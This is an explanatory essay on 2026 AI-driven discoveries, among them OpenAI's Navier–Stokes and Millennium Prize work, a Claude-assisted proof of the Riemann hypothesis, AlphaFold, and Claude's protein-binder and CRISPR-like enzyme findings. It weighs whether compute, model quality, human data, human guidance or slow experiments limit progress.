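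According to OpenAI's unusually full account, the company began training a new internal model on August 28 that did far better than earlier ones on its benchmarks. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. They assigned groups of agents to every unsolved problem in the set. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups had to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others had to prove that they don't. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

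The researchers also assigned some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It replaced their model with a further-trained version when one became available. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes solution 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

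The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, out of about 300 billion for all the problems together. Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million. The internal model's real cost is unknown, but Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars".

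If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours and averaged about 41 tokens a second each. The Euler result took 5,000 agent-hours, which at the same speed comes to about 740 million tokens, or $37,000. The Navier–Stokes result therefore took up to 176 times as many agent-hours, even though the agents started with the Euler solution.

### The human work behind Navier–Stokes

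The idea of adding a smooth outside force came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed it for related equations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, spent almost a year extending this approach with help from Claude and Codex, and in mid-August they used it to show that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force.

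Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting their method after hearing about their progress. OpenAI denied using their prompts or proofs, and its Euler proof differs from theirs and needs no outside force. But it said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If that happened, some of the model's skill on this problem came from very recent human-written text that nobody else had.

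Even without any leak, the rumor was a weak but useful hint. It led OpenAI to try the Millennium problems at that moment and to expect that at least some of them were within reach. Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumor of a bug can be enough for someone to find it with agents.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao described on his blog that month. So OpenAI's 10,000 agents weren't the only way to make progress on the problem, although by then the models had improved and OpenAI's proof was public.

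### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which computing problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another result lowers the upper bound on how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n, from about n^2.37 to n^2.25. The method has no practical use yet, but it is a far bigger theoretical advance than AlphaEvolve's saving of one multiplication in 49.

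Most of the hundreds of math results OpenAI posted came from one agent answering one prompt (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The blog thezvi (2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model that even if the problem was "open", it should "resolve it and present a full solution". Exceptions to this one-prompt procedure include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem (both listed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

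OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so 372 successes is a rate of about 9 percent. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the total was about 12,000 hours of compute, or about 32 hours per family of results.

The rate is rough because a family isn't the same as a problem, and some results advance a problem without solving it. It may also be too low, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Outsiders can't tell how hard the 4,000 problems were because the company hasn't said which ones the model failed to solve. Still, few developers have published any count of attempts. The Google DeepMind figures below come from Quanta Magazine, and the August figure is the rumor mentioned earlier.

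| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August (rumored) | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372 families | 9% |

The first two rows both concern open Erdős problems, but the May attempt covered only those already written in formal logic. The other two sets were broader and probably contained harder problems. Comparing the rows therefore gives only a rough measure of progress, but it makes a large improvement within the year very likely.

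Famous problems don't seem to have been solved less often than others. According to thezvi, the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking. Even if OpenAI had posed all 500, that would be a success rate of 18 percent, about twice the overall rate.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that got thinner higher up the plane. In October, OpenAI excluded them wherever the real part is greater than 7/8. Six weeks later, Alpöge released the full proof, which he had found while working with Claude.

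Alpöge started from an argument, published by Sergei Stepanov in 1969, that proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a suitable polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a repeated zero as many times as it repeats. If every solution is a zero repeated at least ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. Finding repeated zeros involves taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

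Alpöge's substitute is a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain mimics one repetition of a zero. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Alpöge says he chose a simplified problem to start from and decided which two ideas to combine. Claude then suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means 1,000 links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge wrote that dozens of such moments followed and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

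Alpöge's timeline begins with a result in OpenAI's October release and ends on November 16, 41 days later. Mathematics written by OpenAI's AI had thus become prior literature for Claude within weeks. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed how much compute the proof took, and his announcement didn't give the version of Claude.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organizations that maintain Lean and its main library certified it within a day. They ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have themselves been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. People still had to confirm that the theorem at the top of the file was the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can't check that.

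Earlier attempts suggest that the proof took more than asking a model for it. Anthropic had previously asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and Claude failed but found a lesser result. OpenAI's agents had also worked on it in September before the company moved them to Navier–Stokes. By November, a specialist was guiding the model, there was a new result to build on, and the model may have improved. These changes happened together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

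### What token prices leave out

| Discovery | Model | Inference compute | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack, July | Claude Mythos Preview | About $100,000 | One researcher worked with the model |
| Ten results, August | Internal Astra | About $200 per result, without failures | Chose the problems and prepared the papers |
| Navier–Stokes, September | New internal OpenAI model | About $6.5 million | Chose the problem versions, moved agents and shared insights between groups |
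| 372 families, October | Same OpenAI model | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, without failures | Chose the problems and usually wrote one prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude, version undisclosed | Undisclosed | A specialist steered for about six weeks |

These prices cover the use of a finished model, not the training run, whose cost the developer spreads over all its customers. If a model cost $500 million to develop and had produced only the ten August results, each would have cost $50 million. That calculation is unfair because the same model also writes software and answers questions, but a customer can pay $200 for tokens only because someone has already paid for the training. Token prices also include a profit margin, so they are an imperfect measure of even inference compute.

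Comparing compute in FLOP avoids the problem of prices. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter. The size of OpenAI's model isn't public, but 2 trillion parameters is a reasonable guess, since that is the best size for the largest known training run under the 20-token rule. At that size, producing 130 billion tokens took about 2 × (2 × 10^12) × (1.3 × 10^11) = 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a thousandth of the compute in that training run, and roughly what it took to train Chinchilla in 2022. Reading tokens also takes compute, and agents that exchange millions of messages read a great deal, but even ten times the estimate would be about 1 percent of the training run.

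One of the most expensive known attempts at a mathematical problem cost little compared with training, but that doesn't show that training compute is the limiting factor. If 1 percent more inference compute is much cheaper than 1 percent more training compute, a developer may do best to spend more on inference first.

### What each input explains

Inference compute mattered for Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI hasn't reported whether 1,000 agents, or one, could have solved it. If a group a tenth the size failed in several tries, that would be good evidence that the size of the swarm was decisive. The October results suggest that most open problems don't need a swarm, since a single agent solved hundreds of them. Developers could have bought billions of tokens from older models in 2024 or 2025, but nobody got a comparable result that way.

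The model itself probably explains more. OpenAI cites the new model's "step change in performance" as one of its two reasons for attempting the Millennium problems. The agents started four days after training began and finished four days after that. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months, so the new training was probably reinforcement learning or some other post-training of an existing model, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The improvement continued, and within a month of training the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

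OpenAI also hasn't described the model's architecture, so a new design could be responsible for part of the jump, which would make architecture more important than the public record suggests. But Astra and Claude Fable, which came from different companies, solved some of the same problems. If a special architecture was necessary, both companies must have found one. It's simpler to suppose that both did more of the kinds of training they were already doing.

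Every result depended on human text, but the growth of that text can't explain the timing. Mathematicians added only slightly to it between the spring and the autumn of 2026, while the models went from one famous result to hundreds. The models had become better at using papers that had been available for years. More human text would probably have helped much less than a better model, though a few recent papers may be exceptions. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work gave the agents a direction that might have taken them much longer to find alone.

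Human guidance varied most. For the October results, people did little more than pick the problem and write the prompt, while Alpöge brought years of expertise in number theory to his work with Claude. Guidance didn't rise consistently with the difficulty of the problem, but the two hardest problems got the most attention from specialists. Someone could test the value of guidance by giving the same Claude model only the October results and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Until someone does, it's reasonable to credit Alpöge with choosing a direction that Claude might not have found.

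Solving problems posed in advance doesn't show that models can invent a theory. But according to Understanding AI, Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were pretty sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. A chain of theta lifts used in place of repeated zeros looks like such a connection, although mathematicians have only begun to study it.

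### Failures and cheap checking

A success rate of 9 percent is useful only if the correct proofs are easy to find. Experts would have to read about 11 of the 4,000 attempted proofs, many of them over 100 pages long, to find one correct proof. Lean can check the proofs using some computing time, provided that the model can write them in Lean. According to Harvey, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, thinks mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless artificial practice, unlike cancer research and military strategy. Cryptography and software are closer to mathematics in this respect, because a researcher can test an attack on a smaller version of the system.

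Translating a proof into Lean can be a large project, however. The model's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but a later formalization took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean, as Epoch AI notes. In October, only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with a Lean proof, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). The others depended mainly on the model's own checking until mathematicians could read the papers. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Three errors in more than 700 manuscripts would be a very low rate, but mathematicians had only just begun to read them.

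The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had asked companies to disclose their models, prompts and compute. Lists of the problems that models failed to solve would be just as valuable for finding what limits discovery. If those problems needed more steps than the solved ones, longer runs might be enough. If they mostly needed concepts missing from the literature, that would support the view that the models themselves lack something. Harvey suggests fixing a set of open problems in advance and counting every failure, which would also prevent developers from choosing problems after seeing the results.

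### Solutions without understanding

Many mathematicians object that a solution nobody understands isn't the discovery they wanted. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. More than 8,000 of their colleagues later signed it. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, the declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, "conceptual understanding and insight". On this view, mathematicians cared about the Riemann hypothesis mainly because they hoped the search for a proof would force someone to find new ideas that were useful elsewhere. Most of them already believed the hypothesis was true.

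Collas (2026) makes the same point more strongly in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling theorems and proofs the residue of the work and human understanding its product. If so, an AI that produces thousands of proofs may even do harm, because a solved problem attracts fewer people who might have developed a theory around it. There is some evidence of this. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because he saw no point once AI had started to solve them.

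Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the objection will not hold up over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he notes that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians have come to accept computer-assisted proofs and a classification of finite simple groups that runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

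The aftermath of the unit distance result supports him and suggests that people can learn from a machine's proof if it is short enough to read. OpenAI lists five papers by mathematicians and computer scientists that built on the result within months. One of them, by Thomas Bloom and three others, disproved another long-standing conjecture in the case of real numbers. Wouter van Doorn, who solves Erdős problems in his spare time, told Quanta Magazine that the proofs he writes after studying a model's output are simpler and more general than the model's.

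Alpöge claims that he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but he held back a written version because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". He expects others to simplify the argument enormously, perhaps very soon.

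The two sides partly disagree about which output to count. Specialists had wanted a proof for more than 160 years, so the proof counts as a discovery in the ordinary sense, and the limits on producing such proofs lie mostly in the models and their training. If the goal is understanding, the time of people who can read and explain the results is the scarce input, and more compute won't help unless some of it goes into finding shorter proofs. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist who signed the declaration and also sits on OpenAI's advisory group, told the Hindustan Times that a problem's importance eventually depends on the new avenues it opens up. By that measure, it's too early to judge most of the October results.

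## Discoveries in biology, chemistry and materials

Biologists had an AI system they couldn't fully interpret years before mathematicians did. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining why it folds that way, and researchers value it because the predictions usually match experiments. It is useful for comparing the three explanations because Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's data, design and training time.

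### What went into AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months to years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the shapes of about 100,000 unique proteins were known, out of billions of known sequences. Experimenters deposit these structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971.

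The archive of protein structures is tiny compared with the datasets used to train language models. If a typical protein has 300 amino acids, 100,000 structures give the positions of 30 million amino acids, whereas the largest text datasets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens.

AlphaFold 2 also drew on a much larger supply of protein sequences, which are cheap to collect. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because a mutation in one may do less harm if its neighbor changes to fit. Lining up versions of the same protein from many species therefore gives hints about which parts touch. The largest sequence database that AlphaFold searched held 2.2 billion proteins, nearly all of unknown shape.

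The developers built some geometry into the network. It keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and passes information between them through 48 blocks. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network uses two sides of each such triangle to correct the third. A second part of the network places each amino acid in space and adjusts its position and orientation. The whole network then runs three more times, each time using the output of the previous run.

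Finally, the developers trained the network partly on its own predictions. They trained a first version on the experimental structures, used it to predict the shapes of 355,993 other proteins, and then trained the same design from scratch, with predictions making up three-quarters of the examples. The first version had seen all the related sequences for each protein, but the second saw only some of them, so it had to learn to reach the same answer from less evidence. This may be why the generated data helped even though no verifier checked it.

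All this took little compute. The developers used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Each core can do at most about 5 × 10^13 operations a second, so the run took at most about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the largest known training run. Adding the first version and the other four final networks would bring the total to about 4 × 10^22. The experiments behind the design probably took far more, but even a hundred times that total would be under 1 percent of the largest known run.

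DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet released. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

### Which input was scarce

Jumper and colleagues tested how much the sequence databases mattered by repeating the contest predictions without some of them. They scored each prediction from 0 to 100, based on how many amino acids were close to their true positions. The average score fell by 0.4 points without the largest database and by 0.7 without another large one. It fell by 6.1 without both, so each could largely make up for the loss of the other. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30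 known relatives, and improves little beyond 100.

AlphaFold's developers also removed parts of the network and its training one at a time. With only one of its two methods for correcting triangles, the network still predicted structures very accurately, though less so than with both. Training on experimental structures alone also gave high accuracy, and adding structures the network had predicted itself improved it considerably. According to *Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold, its success is largely the sum of separate contributions.

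A shortage of data can't explain why the other teams did worse. They could all download the same structures, and several used the same large sequence database. The first AlphaFold, which won the contest for DeepMind in 2018, is an even closer comparison. It learned from 29,427 structures in the archive, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. It used a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, to predict distances between amino acids (*Before and after AlphaFold2*). It was accurate on 24 of the 43 targets that had no known relative with a solved structure. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures released by April 2018, so the archive had barely grown between the two systems.

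The architecture and training method were therefore probably the limiting factor between 2018 and 2020. The comparison can't separate their effects, because DeepMind changed both at once and also used more sequences and compute.

But the architecture could be the limit only because the data already existed. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy guesses that the structures took 100,000 PhD-years of work. At $100,000 a year, that would be $10 billion. The final training run would have cost under $100,000 at the rate that the science policy think tank IFP estimates for DeepMind's weather model GenCast. By these rough figures, the data cost 100,000 times as much as the compute, but governments and charities had paid for the data over half a century, and the archive provided it for free.

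Now that AlphaFold 2's design is public, data is scarce again for some kinds of protein. The model is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives and for those that take their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. IFP adds that it reveals little about protein regions that have no fixed shape to record. IFP also claims that AlphaFold can only predict regions similar to those in its training data, which seems too strong. On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close match in the training set, Jumper and colleagues found a median error of only 1.46 ångströms.

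### Materials that exist only in simulation

In materials science, developers can generate training data by computer. Google DeepMind's GNoME and Microsoft's MatterGen, which propose new crystals, both learned from the Materials Project. Its entries come from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for calculating a material's properties. A trained model approximates these calculations much faster, which matters because there are so many possible materials. Eighty elements form 3,160 pairs but about 1.6 million sets of four, and each set allows many proportions and arrangements.

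As with proof checkers in mathematics, software checks the candidates, so a developer can use compute to generate data. But a correct proof is the result mathematicians wanted, whereas calculating that a crystal would be stable doesn't show that anyone can make it or would want to.

The dispute over GNoME is about that gap. IFP, citing a 2024 critique by Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, reports that materials scientists doubt that most of the proposed materials can be made, or that their properties would differ much from those of existing materials. For example, replacing one rare-earth metal in a known crystal with its neighbor in the periodic table gives a new formula, but usually a very similar material. Few specialists would call that a discovery, even if the prediction is correct.

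Making a new material can take years, because chemists often have to build equipment and search for the right temperature, pressure and mix of ingredients. A longer list of candidate materials lets them choose better ones to try, but it doesn't include instructions for making them. A bigger model trained on the same simulations wouldn't provide instructions either, because the simulations don't include that information.

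### Data that doesn't fit together, or doesn't exist

Drug chemistry has plenty of measurements, but they are hard to combine. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes scientific data as costly and inconsistent in form and, like Bisht and colleagues, notes that the published record favors positive results. If one laboratory's method gives readings twice as high as another's, and the two test different drugs, a model trained on the pooled results will rank the first laboratory's drugs too high. More data from the same laboratories won't correct this error. Protein structures avoid most of this problem because every entry is a list of atomic positions.

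In cell biology, much of the data doesn't exist yet, so even a larger model can't learn from it. Researchers would like to track interactions among many different molecules in a cell over time, but the instruments for this are still being developed. Neuroscientists face similar problems in recording brain activity, and IFP notes that no data standard is fully accepted in neuroscience.

### Whether biological models improve with scale

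AlphaFold's measured accuracy gains from adding related sequences level off early. The DNA model Evo 2 is a larger test. The Arc Institute trained it on genetic sequences from all domains of life. The final run used 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10 million by IFP's estimate, at least 100 times the estimate for AlphaFold 2. Evo 2 can relate stretches of DNA that are far apart, predict which mutations may cause illness, and write new sequences.

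It can't yet handle diseases caused by several mutations acting together. To address this, IFP proposes new kinds of data, such as genomes linked to people's traits, and knowledge of how molecules in a cell interact. Making the model bigger probably won't be enough by itself. If people commonly differ at 10 million places in the genome, there are about 50 trillion pairs of differences. Even recording one trait for every person alive would supply only 8 billion measurements, so to learn about pairs, a model has to find regularities that hold across many of them. A bigger model might find more of these regularities, but only if the data contains them.

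IFP's judgment isn't based on a controlled experiment, though. To establish a scaling law for biology, researchers would need many training runs that vary model size and data separately, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for text. They would also need to measure something biologists care about, since better prediction of the next letter of DNA may not mean better prediction of disease.

### General-purpose models design proteins

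General-purpose language models began to produce laboratory results of their own in 2026. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported that two Claude models had designed successful binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets. Finding a binder is often an early step toward a drug and has usually taken a specialist weeks or months. Between 22 and 35 percent of the models' designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the setup, compared with 10 to 15 percent in typical projects.

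Claude Mythos Preview had a 40 percent success rate on one target, RBX1, compared with 3.7 percent for human entrants in an earlier competition (eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*). This probably overstates Claude's advantage, because an open competition attracts entrants of very different skill. The comparison with typical projects is fairer, although Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

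Better designs can replace some experiments, though each design still needs a test. If one design in eight works, a laboratory has to test 23 to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 28.5 percent, the middle of Claude's range, it has to test 9. Binding is only the beginning of drug development. One group of Claude's designs bound the human, monkey and mouse versions of a target involved in inflammation. This is useful because drug developers test in animals before people, but those tests take a long time. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, had 17 candidates under development in autumn 2026 but had not yet turned any of them into a medicine, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*.

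Claude also sped up some chemical analysis. eWeek reports that Claude Opus 5, given a short prompt, interpreted raw files from two kinds of laboratory instrument in 23 and 19 minutes. Someone still has to make the sample and run the instruments.

### Google's co-scientist

Google DeepMind's AI co-scientist, released by Google in May 2026, helps choose what to test. Several copies of the Gemini model propose, examine and improve hypotheses. The Economist sees the system as a sign that DeepMind is moving from specialized systems toward general ones.

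In the system's best-known test, the earlier one on drug-resistant bacteria, the laboratory had already done the experiments, so it could check the five hypotheses without further work. A team without the answer would have had to test them, and testing five ideas in random order takes three attempts on average to reach the right one. A good list could still save years. But people had picked the question and supplied the background, so the case doesn't show how often such lists contain a right answer.

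### Anthropic's CRISPR-like system

The most disputed result came in September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology lab and the lab's first finding. CRISPR gene editing grew out of a bacterial defense system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. Anthropic wanted to see whether AI could systematically find more such oddities.

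Scientists told Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed these to 3,500 and then to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions, then filed a report for people to review.

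The search used about 210 million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. Even at $50 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra output, it would have cost about $10,500.

Researchers had already found the enzyme in a jumbo phage, an unusually large virus that infects bacteria. Claude connected it with the repeats and with a neighboring gene of unknown function. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. Its scientists then found in laboratory experiments that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs. In CRISPR, short RNAs guide an enzyme to the DNA it should cut, so the RNAs in ART might play a similar role. But nobody knows what ART does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes.

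Dario Amodei wrote that he suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and the shares of gene-editing companies fell. Some biologists were more cautious. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own release. The history of CRISPR suggests that much work may remain, since researchers reported its repeats in 1987 but it became a tool for cutting chosen DNA only in 2012.

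### How much people did

Anthropic described the direction its scientists gave the agents as "high-level". The science writer Carl Zimmer, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, found that the scientists had also given the agents five example enzymes and hadn't described their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, counted four senior molecular biologists among the six authors. The lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR editing. The scientists knew which family of enzymes was worth searching and could tell which of the 20 reports deserved an experiment.

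There was also a priority dispute much like the one over Navier–Stokes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years without publishing. They had used Claude for much of that work and shared drafts and analyses with it. He said their findings might have reached the model through training, but he thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication.

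If Mestre is right about the overlap, ART was already known, but only to his group and the people it had told. The DNA sequences were public, and searching them was inexpensive. The scarce input was the attention of someone who could read hundreds of thousands of entries and recognize a meaningful pattern, and agents supply a great deal of that. Finkelstein told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that AI excels at this kind of needle-in-a-haystack search, which students would find too tiring or boring. Finding out what the system does will still take slow experiments, which more tokens won't shorten much.

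### The loop from hypothesis to experiment

In a closed loop, an AI system proposes a hypothesis, robots ideally run an experiment to test it, and the system revises the hypothesis based on the result. Zitnik writes that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed, but that examples of the whole loop are still often anecdotal. A system running the whole loop would have to learn over days or months from results that are rare, delayed and noisy.

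Noise makes positive results less reliable, especially when few of the hypotheses tested are true. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true, and that an experiment detects 80 percent of the true ones but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of the false ones. Out of 100 hypotheses, it will support about 8 true ones and 4.5 false ones, so a positive result is right only 64 percent of the time. A second, independent positive result raises that to 97 percent. If an AI system proposes hypotheses of which only one in 100 is true, the first positive result is right only 14 percent of the time. A proof that Lean accepts needs no repetition, so a mathematician can use a model that is usually wrong.

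Robots can make experiments faster in narrow fields. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), Benji Maruyama of the US Air Force Research Laboratory described ARES, a robot that learned to grow carbon nanotubes at controlled rates. It planned, ran and analyzed about 100 experiments a day, which is fast for a laboratory. At that rate, though, ARES would take 156 years to do 5.7 million experiments, the number of checks in a reinforcement learning run like that of Khatri and colleagues.

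A closed loop therefore has to learn far more from each trial than such training does, mainly by choosing informative trials. Researchers have used this approach to estimate battery life with less testing. But Yao and colleagues consider closed-loop robots limited to engineered domains, where people have already fixed the task and the measure of success. Maruyama also complained that manufacturers design laboratory equipment for human hands and that the machines lack software to communicate with one another. In 2026, Scripps News quoted Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, as saying that robots still weren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

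### How far slow tests cap the speed of discovery

Duraisamy uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to estimate how much AI can help. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of S, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however large S becomes. Duraisamy guesses that AI could take over more than 90 percent of the work that holds back pure mathematics, which puts the limit above tenfold. For commercial aviation he guesses 30 percent, because engineers still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. That limits the speedup to about 1.4-fold.

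The percentages are guesses, and the law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. Duraisamy acknowledges that AI might change the proportions. If a project takes two months of design and ten months of testing, instant design would save only the two months, a 1.2-fold speedup. But if the better designs also halved the number of tests, the project would take five months, a 2.4-fold speedup. Claude's binders show a gain of this kind. The maximum speedup is lower in drug development, where a trial in people takes years even if every earlier choice was perfect.

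Slow experiments limit the data a model can learn from and delay finding out whether its ideas work. They are therefore a stronger candidate for the limiting factor in laboratory science than training compute, architecture or human text. At the workshop where Maruyama spoke, Peter Madrid of the drug-discovery company Synfini also called testing AI designs in the laboratory the main bottleneck. His remark is, if anything, more apt now, because models have improved a great deal and propose more designs worth testing.

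AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute of computing time, while finding it by experiment takes months. Physical simulation of folding had proved too hard. Cunningham distinguishes fields with many independent parts from fields with a few regularities, which helps to explain why learning from data worked. Protein shapes looked like the first kind but turned out to be closer to the second. A large set of old experiments can therefore replace many new ones if the results follow common patterns and were recorded consistently.

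### New datasets or general models

IFP wants governments and charities to repeat this success in other fields by deliberately building datasets, and its proposals depend on what is missing. If data exists but is scattered, scientists need common standards and an archive, and language models could do some of the reformatting. If well-defined experiments would produce the data, automated laboratories could run them. The British government's OpenBind project, for example, aims to measure how a large number of small molecules attach to proteins. If nobody can yet make the measurement, as in much of cell biology, funders would first have to pay for new instruments.

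IFP also recommends contests with a fixed task and measure of success, like the one AlphaFold won. Protein folding suited AI partly because experimenters kept supplying unpublished structures to test predictions against. Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments on materials and DNA suggest that such a dataset should cover many different cases instead of repeating a few.

The main reply is that general models will overtake specialized ones, as Sutton's bitter lesson predicts, so funders shouldn't build a new AlphaFold for each field. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told The Economist that his company is "bitter lesson-pilled". It is betting that the best model for any one task will be one that can do all tasks. There is some early evidence that skills carry over between tasks. In preliminary work led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, training a version of Alibaba's Qwen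 on protein-folding questions also improved its spatial, scientific and general reasoning.

That result supports general models, but it also supports IFP's case for data, because Liu's team had to train the model on protein questions to get the gain. IFP's answer to the bitter lesson is that datasets are worth building whichever kind of model performs better, because developers can also use them to train or fine-tune a general model, or give them to a finished one to analyze.

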